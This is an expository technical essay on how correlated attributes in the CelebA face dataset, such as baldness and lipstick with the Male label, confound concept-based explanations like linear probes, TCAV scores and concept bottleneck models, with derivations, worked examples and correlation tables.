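# Spurious correlations as confounders of concept explanations, with CelebA as the main example

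## CelebA, concept explanations and the question they answer

A concept explanation uses properties that people can name, such as stripes, baldness or lipstick, rather than pixels, to describe what an image classifier relies on. Researchers developed these explanations because people cannot interpret the raw numbers inside a classifier. The explanations become unreliable when the named properties occur together in the photographs, because reliance on one property can then be mistaken for reliance on another.

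CelebA is a public collection of celebrity photographs. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a face in it has the label Male, and an explanation lists baldness among the features the classifier relies on. This is plausible because baldness is correlated with the Male label in these photographs, but the classifier could instead be responding to beards, jaws or the absence of makeup, which bald men tend to share. The claim remains untested until someone edits a photograph of a bald man to give him hair, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the prediction changes.

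Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, trained a network on CelebA's gender label and reached 98.6% accuracy on their test images. To look for the concept "bald" in the network, they moved a black patch across each picture and recorded where it changed the score of a small additional classifier for baldness. The resulting maps highlighted foreheads and bare scalps, and they concluded that the network had learnt a feature "strongly correlated to a target class". But they didn't measure how the patches changed the gender prediction, and the paper reports no test of that prediction with baldness removed. The baldness classifier also often mistook hats for bald heads. The experiment is decent evidence that something like baldness can be read from the network, but it doesn't show whether the gender prediction depends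 on it.

### The dataset and its labels

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, all taken from the internet, according to its distribution page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, from MMLAB at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, called attributes, such as Bald, Goatee, Smiling, Wearing Lipstick, Young and Male. Any of them can be the target, the label the classifier learns to predict. If the target is Male, the other 39 are candidate concepts. Many of these are heavily skewed toward one gender, and *Attention IoU* (2025) cites an earlier count of 13 attributes with extreme imbalance.

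TensorFlow, a software library that offers a copy of the dataset, lists 162,770 images for training, 19,867 for validation and 19,962 for testing. *SEMASIA* (2026) calls this the official split. It divides the images by person, so nobody in the training images appears in the test images. Lucieri and colleagues made their own split (129,664, 32,415 and 40,520 images), so their 98.6% is not directly comparable with results on the official test set.

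Little is known about how CelebA's images were labelled. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the dataset, says only that "a professional labeling company" annotated them. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that the Male label records how someone classified a face from its appearance. It does not record the person's biological sex or the gender they would report. A "gender classifier" trained on CelebA therefore learns to reproduce the annotators' judgements, and the annotators may themselves have relied on beards and makeup.

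Some of the labels are also wrong, and Bald is among the worst. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people re-examine samples of images and settle on a value for each. They judged that 43.4% of 500 images with the Bald label did not show a bald person. The error rate was 0.41% among 972 images without the label. For Male, the error rates were 4.2% with the label and 0.18% without it.

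Wu and colleagues nevertheless count Bald among the attributes that people can label consistently, since their two annotators, working independently, disagreed on only 18 of 1,000 images. That seems generous, because only about 3% of the images in their check for duplicate photographs had the label. At that rate, 1,000 images would include about 30 bald heads, so 18 disagreements is a lot. *MAAD-Face* (2020), which compares several face datasets, estimated 85% accuracy for CelebA over all attributes, but cautioned that such figures are indicators and not absolute values. An explanation that uses CelebA's Bald label describes whatever the annotators marked as bald, including many heads with hair.

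### Inside a classifier: layers, activations and linear probes

A CelebA photograph in its usual cropped form is 218 by 178 pixels with three colour values each, or 116,412 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its activations for that picture, from the previous list. The last layer produces a class score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the labels. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute, so their contents need explaining.

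If a layer produces 2,000 activations, each picture becomes a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions. Bald and non-bald heads may lie in different regions of that space. The linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, tests for this. The researcher keeps the trained network fixed, computes the activations $a$ for pictures whose Bald label is known, and looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for bald heads and negative for the others. The probe's accuracy on fresh pictures measures how well a weighted sum can recover the attribute from that layer. Alain and Bengio found that linear separation of the classes the network was trained on improves steadily from the early layers to the late ones.

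A probe's accuracy can be misleading when an attribute is rare. If 3% of the pictures show bald people, a probe that always predicts "not bald" is right 97% of the time, so researchers commonly balance the number of pictures with and without the attribute. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), for instance, typically uses 500 of each.

A good probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that later layers use it. Networks pick up attributes they weren't trained to predict. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a network only to tell people apart, without attribute labels, and found individual units whose response varied with gender and race.

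### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, took the direction that such a linear classifier finds and measured how the class score changes along it. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), has two steps.

The auditor first collects pictures that show the concept, plus a batch of random pictures, and runs both through the network up to some layer $l$. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the concept pictures, is the concept vector $v$. Its length is set to one. (There are other ways of computing a concept vector, and they can give different directions.)

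The next step uses a directional derivative. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of picture $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at picture $x$ is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v.$$

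In words, the auditor nudges the activations a very small distance along the concept vector and records how fast the class score rises or falls. The TCAV score is the share of the pictures of class $k$ for which it rises. If the class has $N$ pictures and the derivative is positive for $N^{+}$ of them, then

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{N^{+}}{N}.$$

If the derivative along the Bald concept vector is positive for 80 of 100 photographs with the Male label and negative for the other 20, the TCAV score is 80/100 = 0.8.

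As Kim and colleagues note, the formula keeps only the sign of each derivative, so the 0.8 does not measure the size of an effect. It does not mean that baldness accounts for 80% of the decision, or that 80 predictions would flip if the men had hair. Suppose the 80 positive derivatives are all 0.001 and the 20 negative ones are all −5. The score is still 0.8, but the average derivative is about −1, so on average a small step towards "bald" lowers the Male score.

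At the last layer before the class scores, the TCAV score carries even less information. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the common design in which the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, $w_k \cdot a + b_k$. The gradient is then $w_k$ for every picture, so the derivative is always $w_k \cdot v$. A single concept vector can therefore only give a score of 0 or 1, and the score is 1 whether $w_k \cdot v$ is large or barely above zero.

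Random pictures also produce a vector, and therefore a score, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random pictures, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. They also lower the significance threshold to correct for multiple tests. Aslam and colleagues use only 30 vectors per concept and a 5% threshold. The test catches some errors. In one layer of an image classifier, it eliminated "dotted", which had a high score for the class zebra.

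The test detects instability. If most of the bald heads in the concept pictures belong to men with beards, replacing the random pictures will not remove the beards, and all 500 vectors can share the same confound. A significant score shows that the direction matters to the class score in a repeatable way, but not what the direction represents.

Another problem is that TCAV moves activations, while the question about the bald man concerns a change in the photograph. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that giving him hair would move his activations backwards along $v$. Kim and colleagues reported that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image classifier. This is a useful warning of possible bias, but it doesn't measure how the "apron" score would change if a man wore the same apron in the same kitchen.

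### Concept bottleneck models

Probes and TCAV examine an existing network, whereas a concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) writes the model's prediction as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the picture $x$ into one score per concept and $f$ computes the target from those scores alone. In one of the paper's examples, the concepts include bone spurs and the target is the severity of arthritis. A CelebA version could first predict Bald, Goatee and Wearing Lipstick, then use those three scores to predict Male. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses ten CelebA attributes, including Male, in one experiment.

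The appeal is that the second part can be inspected. Suppose it computes the Male score as 2 × Bald + 3 × Goatee − 4 × Wearing Lipstick. Raising the Bald score from 0.1 to 0.9 then raises the Male score by exactly 1.6, and no further test is needed. The model certainly uses its Bald score, but that score may not respond only to baldness. If $g$ learnt it from photographs in which bald men usually have beards, a beard may raise it too. Errors in the training labels can also affect the score, since a bottleneck model learns its concepts from those labels, and more than four in ten positive Bald labels in CelebA appear to be wrong.

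Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels but receives predicted scores when the model is in use. In sequential training, $g$ is trained first and $f$ learns from its predictions. Joint training fits both at once, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets the balance between concept accuracy and target accuracy. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to predict the target less well.

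Concept scores can also carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this on images of handwritten digits, with labels arranged so that knowing the concept doesn't help predict the target. The model still predicted the target with high accuracy. It could do this because $g$ passes on graded scores rather than a yes or no, and the difference between 0.58 and 0.62 can encode something else about the picture. A list of concept weights from such a model would be misleading, even though it would look readable.

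### Training set and audit set

The training set is the images the classifier learnt from. The audit set is the images used to compute an explanation. It includes the concept pictures, the pictures without the concept, and the class pictures used to calculate a TCAV score. The two sets need not overlap. For example, Aslam and colleagues trained networks to recognise melanoma on one collection of skin images and took their concept pictures from another.

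If nearly all bald people in the training set are labeled Male, the classifier may learn to use baldness to predict that label. If it does, an explanation that lists baldness is correct, and any objection should be to the classifier. But the classifier may just as easily ignore baldness if beards and makeup already predict the label well enough.

Correlations in the audit set affect the explanation but not the classifier. Two auditors could test the same network for the concept of baldness using different comparisons. One compares CelebA photographs of bald people, who are mostly men, with random CelebA photographs, more than half of which show women. Her concept vector will probably capture beards and the absence of lipstick as well as baldness, so the network's Male score may well rise along it even if baldness itself makes no difference. The other auditor compares bald men with men who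 have hair, which removes much of the difference in these other features. The classifier cannot explain any difference between their TCAV scores, because it is the same in both audits.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in a melanoma task that the choice of pictures without the concept can substantially change what a concept vector means. They studied skin lesions rather than faces, but the mechanism does not depend on what the photographs show.

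Each CelebA picture comes with 40 labels, so it is convenient to take both the network's training images and the concept examples from the dataset. The same correlation can then affect both what the network learns and the concept vector, so a TCAV score of 0.8 for Bald could come from a network that uses baldness or from one that does not.

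## Associated with the target, encoded in the model, used by the model

A high TCAV score for Bald could mean that baldness occurs together with the Male label in the photographs, that a probe can read baldness from the network's activations, or that the network's output depends on it. Each possibility needs its own test, and people easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Write $A$ for an attribute and $Y$ for the target, each equal to 1 when the label is present and 0 when it is absent. The attribute is associated with the target in a set of images if

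$$P(A=1 \mid Y=1) \neq P(A=1 \mid Y=0).$$

Anyone with the labels can check whether a concept is associated with the target without using a classifier, but the answer holds only for that set of images. Waterbirds, for example, is a collection of bird photographs with replaced backgrounds. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that 95% of its training landbirds appear on land, but only half of its test landbirds do. A classifier that learnt to rely on the background will still rely on it in the test images, where the background no longer indicates the type of bird.

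The attribute is encoded at a layer if a probe can predict it on new images better from that layer's activations than from the target label alone. This baseline is stricter than common practice. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), for example, compares a probe's accuracy with that of always giving the more common answer. But a layer that separates men from women carries some information about every attribute correlated with gender, and in CelebA this is enough to make a probe for baldness look good.

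The classifier uses the attribute if changing only that attribute in an image changes the classifier's output. If $f(x)$ is the output on image $x$ and $x'$ is the counterfactual image, then $f(x') \neq f(x)$ for at least some images. Even a change of a millionth meets this definition, so in practice someone has to decide how large a change matters.

### How the three relations combine

None of these relations guarantees the next. The table gives an example of each combination for a classifier whose target is Male. The networks are invented to keep the examples simple.

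| Associated | Encoded | Used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Lipstick, if the Male score falls when someone paints lipstick onto a face |
| yes | yes | no | Baldness, if the layer has an activation for bare scalps but the Male score gives it zero weight |
| yes | no | no | Baldness, if the layer has a single activation, which measures lipstick |
| no | yes | yes | Blur, if the network detects it and gives less extreme scores to blurred pictures |
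| no | yes | no | Narrow eyes, if the layer has an activation for them but the Male score gives it zero weight |
| no | no | no | Whether the photographer worked on a Tuesday |
| yes or no | no | yes | Eyeglasses, in the contrived network described next |

An attribute the model uses is usually encoded in every layer, since any influence on the output has to pass through the layers, but there are exceptions. Suppose the last layer has a single activation, which is 1 if the person wears either a hat or glasses but not both, and suppose half of all people wear hats, whether or not they wear glasses. Adding glasses to any picture then flips the activation, and the output with it. But the activation is 1 for half of the people with glasses and half of the people without, so no probe can read glasses from that layer. A probe could still read glasses from an earlier layer, so a failed probe at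 one layer doesn't rule out use.

An attribute can be associated with the target but only weakly encoded in the model, even when it helps define the target. Lucieri and colleagues trained several networks on synthetic pictures whose class depends on combinations of small shapes, such as a hexagon together with a star. ResNet50 classified 93.5% of the pictures correctly, and probes for the individual shapes averaged 81.1% accuracy. SE-ResNeXt-50 classified more pictures correctly (95.6%), but its probes averaged only 72.8%. Perhaps it stored the combinations and discarded some of the separate shapes, but this is hard to tell because the averages include two shapes that have no bearing on the class.

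Attributes that are associated with the target and encoded in the model, but not used by it, produce false alarms. They are probably common, because many classifiers sit on top of a network trained for another purpose. Zaigrajew and colleagues froze DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, and trained only a small classifier on top of it to predict Male. DINOv2's activations were fixed before the gender task began, so finding baldness encoded in them is no evidence that the gender classifier relies on it.

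Their results come close to a measured example of attributes that a model encodes but doesn't use. A random picture with a given attribute got a higher probe score than a random picture without it 88% of the time, on average across the 39 attributes. Removing each probe's direction $v$ from the activations $h$, by replacing $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)v$, changed the gender classifier's accuracy by an average of 0.02 percentage points.

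This doesn't show that the attributes are unused. The accuracy figure covers only images without the attribute, so the figure for Bald excludes bald people. Removing one direction may also leave much of the information about the attribute in place. Avitan and colleagues used a method designed to remove all the information a linear probe could use to detect lipstick from the activations of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. A new, nonlinear probe still recognised lipstick with an accuracy 40 points above that of always giving the more common answer.

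The choice of direction matters too. For each attribute, Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried using the difference between the average activations for images with and without it as the direction. Removing that direction changed gender accuracy by 15.3 points. These directions are much more similar to one another than the probes' directions are, so each probably carries some gender information along with its own attribute.

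### Associations in CelebA

Several groups have measured how CelebA's attributes correlate with gender. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, list the share of women among the images with each attribute, counting images without the Male label as women. Zaigrajew and colleagues count the training images with each attribute and report which other label most often accompanies it. That label is Male for Bald and Mustache but No Beard for Wearing Lipstick, so their list doesn't show what share of the Wearing Lipstick images are labeled Male. Avitan and colleagues report the absolute values of correlation coefficients on the training images.

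| Attribute | Training images with it (Zaigrajew and colleagues) | Share of these labelled Male (Zaigrajew and colleagues) | Women among images with it (Celis and Keswani) | Size of correlation with Male (Avitan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Makeup | 62,555 (38.4%) | – | 100% | 0.68 |
| Wearing Lipstick | 76,437 (47.0%) | – | 99% | 0.80 |
| Blond Hair | 24,267 (14.9%) | – | 94% | 0.31 |
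| Narrow Eyes | 18,869 (11.6%) | – | 56% | 0.02 |
| Eyeglasses | 10,521 (6.5%) | 79.42% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Goatee | 10,337 (6.4%) | 99.90% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Mustache | 6,642 (4.1%) | 99.96% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Bald | 3,713 (2.3%) | 99.63% | 0% | 0.18 (own calculation, below) |

Women make up 58% of the training images, so the 56% for Narrow Eyes is close to what chance would give. Celis and Keswani's figures are rounded, so their 0% for Bald is compatible with the dozen or so bald women that the other count implies.

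### Baldness and lipstick compared

Baldness is the hard case, because it predicts the Male label almost perfectly when it is present and yet adds little to the prediction overall. The training set has 162,770 images, of which 68,261 (41.9%) have the Male label. Of the 3,713 bald people, 99.63%, or about 3,700, are men. The share of men who are bald is therefore

$$P(\text{Bald} \mid \text{Male}) \approx \frac{3{,}700}{68{,}261} \approx 5.4\%.$$

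*CAT* (Li and Abd-Almageed, 2022) gives a similar figure, 5% of men labelled bald, for a version of the dataset with equal numbers of men and women. Nearly 95% of men are therefore not labelled bald. Learning that someone is bald raises the probability of the Male label from 41.9% to 99.6%, while learning that they are not bald lowers it only to 40.6%.

The correlation coefficient averages over both situations. For two yes-or-no labels it can be written as

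$$r = \frac{P(\text{Male} \mid \text{Bald}) - P(\text{Male})}{\sqrt{P(\text{Male})\,(1 - P(\text{Male}))}} \times \sqrt{\frac{P(\text{Bald})}{1 - P(\text{Bald})}} \approx \frac{0.996 - 0.419}{0.493} \times 0.153 \approx 0.18.$$

The factor of 0.153 is small because baldness is rare, and it keeps the correlation small. Even if every bald person in the dataset were a man, $r$ would be only 0.18. Eyeglasses have a higher correlation with Male (0.21), although only 79% of the people wearing them are men. Whether baldness counts as strongly associated with the target thus depends on whether one looks at the correlation or at the share of men among bald people, and it is worth checking which one a paper means.

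A classifier could gain little accuracy from baldness alone. Always answering "woman" is right for 58.1% of the training images, and answering "man" for bald people and "woman" for everyone else is right for 60.3%. Lipstick is much more useful, since answering "woman" for people who wear it and "man" for everyone else is right for about 88%.

If a classifier does use baldness, a blind copy that treats every bald person as though they had hair can disagree with it only on pictures of bald people. These are 2.3% of the total, so the copy loses at most 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, and only if the original gets all of these pictures right and the copy gets them all wrong. That is unlikely, because most bald men have other features that suggest the Male label, such as a beard or the absence of makeup. If the copy misses one in ten of the bald men whom the original recognised, the loss is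 about 0.2 points, which is easy to overlook. When Li and Abd-Almageed trained a gender classifier on equal numbers of men and women instead of the full training set, its accuracy changed from 98.6% to 98.5%.

All of these are counts of labels, and Wu and colleagues judged more than 40% of the Bald labels to be wrong. The number of images that actually show a bald head is therefore probably even smaller, and so is the possible loss.

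A model has much more opportunity to learn from lipstick than from baldness. In Li and Abd-Almageed's balanced version of the dataset, 80.1% of women and 1% of men wear lipstick. It appears in about twenty times as many training images as baldness does. A copy of the model that can't detect lipstick could differ from the original on 47% of the images, so lipstick is too common for the argument about rarity to put a useful limit on the loss. The loss might still be small, because other features can replace lipstick. Lipstick's correlation with Heavy Makeup is 0.82, and a network could get much of the same information from the eyes and cheeks.

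### From accuracy to use

Many readers of the table above would conclude that an accurate gender classifier uses lipstick and baldness. Lucieri and colleagues reason in this way when they explain why they chose CelebA. They describe gender classification as a task that relies on attributes such as baldness, moustaches, lipstick and makeup, "which statistically indicate the gender in the given data distribution". Written out, the inference has three premises:

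1. In the training images, the attribute predicts the target.
2. The classifier predicts the target accurately on new images.
3. No classifier could be that accurate without using the attribute.

The conclusion is that the classifier uses the attribute. People usually leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. With it, the first premise is redundant, because the conclusion follows from the second and third.

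For baldness, the first two premises are true, but the third is very doubtful because a classifier that ignored baldness could lose very little accuracy. High accuracy shows only that a classifier recognises many bald men as men. Li and Abd-Almageed's classifier recognised 97.7% of the 7,715 men in the official test set, about 420 of whom are bald. It made about 180 errors on men, so it must have recognised at least 240 of the bald men, even if every error was on a bald man. It could have done so from their scalps or from the rest of their faces.

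For lipstick, nobody has established the third premise, and the same classifier's results give some reason to doubt it. It recognised 99.2% of the women in the test set, missing about 100. Roughly 1,900 of the women in the test set are not labelled as wearing lipstick, if the 99% in the table also holds for the test images. Even if all the errors were among these women, the classifier recognised about 95% of them. It must have used something other than lipstick to do so, which may also work for women who wear lipstick. The classifier could still use lipstick, because a network can rely on several features at once, and removing a woman's lipstick might raise her Male score without changing the prediction.

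A good argument for the inference is that training rewards whatever reduces errors, whether or not it defines the target, and often produces shortcuts. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a test of CLIP on photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in their usual surroundings and some elsewhere, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP did well on the usual surroundings and significantly worse on the unusual ones, which they take as a sign that it relies partly on the background. I find that plausible, but the two sets contain different photographs, which may also differ in pose or difficulty.

 

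Pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect give better evidence. The same benchmark includes such pairs, made by laying a transparent text watermark over a photograph. The researchers selected the watermarks that reduce accuracy the most. When a watermark changes the prediction for an otherwise identical picture, the classifier uses the watermark in the sense defined above.

Differences in performance between groups are harder to interpret. Li and Abd-Almageed trained classifiers for CelebA's other attributes on equal numbers of men and women. For lipstick, the average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with the attribute above those without it) was 99.0 among women and 22.1 among men. Even random ranking would score about 80 among women and 1 among men, because lipstick is so much rarer on men. The gap could also come from the classifier using signs of gender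 as a shortcut to predict lipstick, but Li and Abd-Almageed attribute such gaps to a shortage of examples.

An attribute's association with the target is therefore a reason to test whether the model uses it, and a reasonable guide to which attributes to test first. Someone with time to edit only a few hundred CelebA photographs should test lipstick and makeup before narrow eyes. Choosing by association will miss attributes such as blur, which has a correlation of only 0.02 with Male but could easily affect the model's output.

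### What the localisation maps show about encoding

The black-patch maps that Lucieri and colleagues made for their CelebA gender classifier are evidence about what it encodes. The maps for baldness highlighted bare scalps. Those for lipstick highlighted the lips, and the researchers concluded from this that the network encodes "a lip related concept".

A map that singles out the scalp or the lips makes it less likely that the probe is detecting gender from the face as a whole. The probe's accuracy alone can't show this. Lucieri and colleagues report that the most accurate probes were often those for attributes closely tied to one gender, such as facial hair and makeup, but probes that detected only gender would produce the same pattern. For example, a probe that labels every man "bald" and every woman "not bald" would, by the training counts, be correct for about 99.6% of bald people and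 59% of the others, which gives about 80% accuracy on equal numbers of each. The equivalent probe for lipstick would reach about 89%.

This evidence has limits even as a demonstration of encoding. CelebA has no outlines marking where each attribute appears, so the researchers judged the maps by eye. They also tried a version that uses gradients instead of patches, but it consistently failed to locate baldness, and for lipstick it often highlighted the cheeks as well. The patch method was clearly better on their synthetic pictures, where they did have outlines, which is some reason to trust it over the gradients here.

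The maps don't show whether the network uses lipstick to predict gender, because they track the probe's score and not the Male score. Recording the Male score for the same patched photographs would have taken little extra work, since the network processes them anyway. It would have shown whether the gender prediction depends on the region around the lips, but not whether it depends on lipstick in particular, because a patch over the mouth also hides the shape of the lips. This distinction matters because Lucieri and colleagues think the network quite likely learnt a more abstract difference between male and female lips. If it did, wiping off a woman's lipstick might leave her Male score unchanged, and the lipstick map would still highlight her mouth.

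## Importance taken alone and importance given the other attributes

A classifier that ignores baldness can still get the highest possible TCAV score for it. This follows from two published formulas, the theorem by Aslam and colleagues about the last layer before the class scores and the definition of the pattern vector. The pattern vector is a kind of concept vector that *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

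### How an unused attribute gets the top score

When the class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, $s = w \cdot h + b$, a concept vector $v$ gets a TCAV score of 1 at that layer if $w \cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

Let $A$ be 1 for pictures with the attribute and 0 for pictures without it. The pattern vector is the covariance between the activations and this label, divided by the label's variance:

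$$v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = \bar h_{A=1} - \bar h_{A=0}.$$

Pahde and colleagues prove the second equality for yes-or-no labels. The pattern vector is therefore the average activations of the pictures with the attribute minus the average activations of the pictures without it. Taking the product with $w$ gives

$$w \cdot v = w \cdot \bar h_{A=1} - w \cdot \bar h_{A=0} = \bar s_{A=1} - \bar s_{A=0},$$

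because the constant $b$ cancels. This last step is a deduction from the two formulas. It means that the TCAV score is 1 whenever pictures with the attribute have a higher average class score than pictures without it. An auditor could get the same answer from a spreadsheet of class scores and labels, without looking inside the network.

Suppose a classifier gives every man a Male score of +4 and every woman a score of −4, whatever their hair. In CelebA, 99.63% of the people labelled bald are men. Say that 40% of the others are men too. The average scores are

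$$\bar s_{\text{bald}} = 0.9963 \times 4 - 0.0037 \times 4 \approx 3.97, \qquad \bar s_{\text{rest}} = 0.40 \times 4 - 0.60 \times 4 = -0.80.$$

The difference is about 4.8, so the TCAV score for baldness is 1. But giving a bald man hair would not change his Male score. Among men, those who are bald and those with hair both average 4, so the difference is 0.

The same classifier would get a TCAV score of 1 for any attribute that is slightly more common among men. Narrow Eyes is almost unrelated to gender in CelebA, but the share of men is two or three percentage points higher among people with the label than among the rest. This raises their average Male score by about 0.2, and the TCAV score is again 1. The TCAV score can also indicate the wrong direction for a real effect. If baldness lowered this classifier's Male score by 1, bald people would still average about 3.8 points more than everyone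 else.

The derivation holds only at the last layer, where the gradient is the same for every picture, but some evidence suggests that its consequences extend to earlier layers. Aslam and colleagues trained gender classifiers on CelebA and computed pattern vectors for Bald, Mustache, Wearing Lipstick and Wearing Necktie, using 200 pictures per concept. They then compared the TCAV scores at the last layer with those at earlier layers, where an agreement of 1 means identical scores. In two of their networks, ResNet50 and Inception-v3, agreement was 1.000 at all five earlier layers they tested. In a third, DenseNet121, it ranged from 0.200 to 1.000. These figures are averages that also include a hair-colour classifier.

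Aslam and colleagues see it as an advantage of pattern vectors that the scores barely change between repeated runs. On CelebA, the standard deviation was 0.000 in ResNet50 and Inception-v3. But the invented classifier's wrong score for baldness would be just as stable, because a new sample of pictures is very unlikely to reverse a gap of 4.8 points.

### Pattern vectors and separator vectors

The derivation doesn't cover the concept vectors that Kim and colleagues got by training a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues argue that these vectors often point in the wrong direction, because the weights that best detect a concept differ from the change in activations that the concept causes.

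Their simplest example has two activations. The concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, so its true direction is $(1, 0)$. Both activations also contain noise from a shared source. A classifier can detect the concept better by subtracting some of the second activation from the first, which cancels part of the shared noise. If the noise acts along the direction $(\sin\varphi, \cos\varphi)$ with variance 1, and each activation has further noise of its own with variance $\sigma^2$, the best weight on the second activation, relative to a weight of 1 on the first, is

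$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\varphi\cos\varphi}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\varphi}.$$

With $\varphi = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, this is about −0.67, which turns the separator vector 34 degrees away from the concept. The pattern vector stays at $(1, 0)$ on average, since the noise is the same with and without the concept. Rescaling the activations also changes the direction of separator vectors.

Pahde and colleagues checked this on real networks by making pairs of pictures with and without an inserted concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. They took the difference between a pair's activations as the true direction. Pattern vectors were closer to it than separator vectors at all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, on three datasets. Separator vectors were better for detecting whether a picture contained the concept, as expected.

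They also used each vector to retrain networks that had learnt the timestamp as a shortcut, penalising sensitivity along that vector. On test pictures that all had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy rose from 28% to 69% with the pattern vector, and to 37% with the best separator vector. In three other networks, the pattern vector beat the best separator vector by only 1 to 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that pattern vectors are less affected by noise, although the size of the benefit depends heavily on the network.

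The proof that noise leaves the pattern vector unchanged assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label, so it does not cover correlated attributes. Beards are correlated with baldness in CelebA, so a pattern vector for baldness will include beards, and the two concepts' vectors will be entangled. Pahde and colleagues list separating correlated concepts as future work.

Without noise, a separator vector can avoid this problem. Suppose the first activation $a_1$ is 1 for bald people, the second activation $a_2$ is 1 for men, and the Male score is $8a_2 - 4$. The pattern vector for baldness is about $(1, 0.60)$, because the share of men is 60 percentage points higher among bald people than among the rest. A separator needs only the first activation, so its vector is $(1, 0)$ and $w \cdot v$ is 0.

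Noise in the baldness activation removes this advantage, because gender then helps predict whether someone is bald. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a least-squares separator trained on equal numbers of bald and non-bald people has the direction $(1, 0.20)$. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the direction is $(1, 1.22)$, which has a larger gender component than the pattern vector. Because TCAV uses only the sign of the directional derivative, even the small gender component in $(1, 0.20)$ gives baldness a score of 1.

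### The choice of audit set

For the classifier that responds only to gender, the difference in average scores is 8 times the difference between the share of men among bald people and the share of men among the rest. Both shares depend on which pictures the auditor chooses. The table applies this calculation to four audit sets, with the classifier unchanged.

| Audit set | Men among the bald | Men among the rest | Difference in average Male score | TCAV score for baldness |
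|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, as in the example | 99.63% | 40% | +4.8 | 1 |
| CelebA with equal numbers of men and women | 99.7% | 49% | +4.1 | 1 |
| Men only | 100% | 100% | 0 | no stable value |
| Bald women and men with hair | 0% | 100% | −8 | 0 |

In the men-only set, small random differences in sampling would determine the sign. Over many runs the average score would be near 0.5, and the concept would fail the significance test. The confounding depends on the share of men on each side of the comparison, so having equal numbers of men and women overall helps little, because nearly all the bald people are still men.

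*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concept scores can shift substantially in practice with the choice of audit set and with small changes to the concept pictures. The derivation offers one reason for this sensitivity, though not necessarily the only one.

### Comparisons within groups

The importance of an attribute given the other attributes is what remains when the comparison holds those others fixed. For a single control, such as gender, the auditor computes

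$$\Delta(z) = \bar s_{A=1,\,Z=z} - \bar s_{A=0,\,Z=z}$$

separately for each value $z$ of the control $Z$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0 among men and 0 among women. If baldness really raised the Male score by 1, $\Delta$ would be 1 in both groups.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, follow this principle when they compute concept vectors. They take all the pictures, with and without the concept, from one class. Otherwise, they note, the pattern vector points towards a mixture of the concept and the features that define the class. For baldness in a gender classifier, this means comparing bald men with men who have hair. CelebA's training set has about 3,700 pictures of bald men and 64,600 of men with hair, which is plenty for this comparison.

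But bald men may also differ from other men in age, beards and glasses. Suppose the classifier gives bearded men +6 and other men +4, and that half of the bald men have beards but only 30% of the rest do. Bald men then average 5.0 and the rest average 4.6, so baldness again gets a TCAV score of 1, even among men only. The auditor would have to hold beards, age and glasses fixed too. The 39 labels other than baldness are all yes-or-no, which allows about 550 billion combinations, so most combinations have no example among CelebA's 202,599 pictures.

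The usual compromise when controlling for one or two attributes is a balanced audit set, which has the same number of pictures in every group. The rarest group limits the size of the set, as Delzer and Bender note about balanced sets for retraining. CelebA's training images include only about 14 people labelled both bald and female. A set balanced for baldness and gender would have about 14 pictures in each of its four groups, and some of the people labelled as bald women are probably mislabelled.

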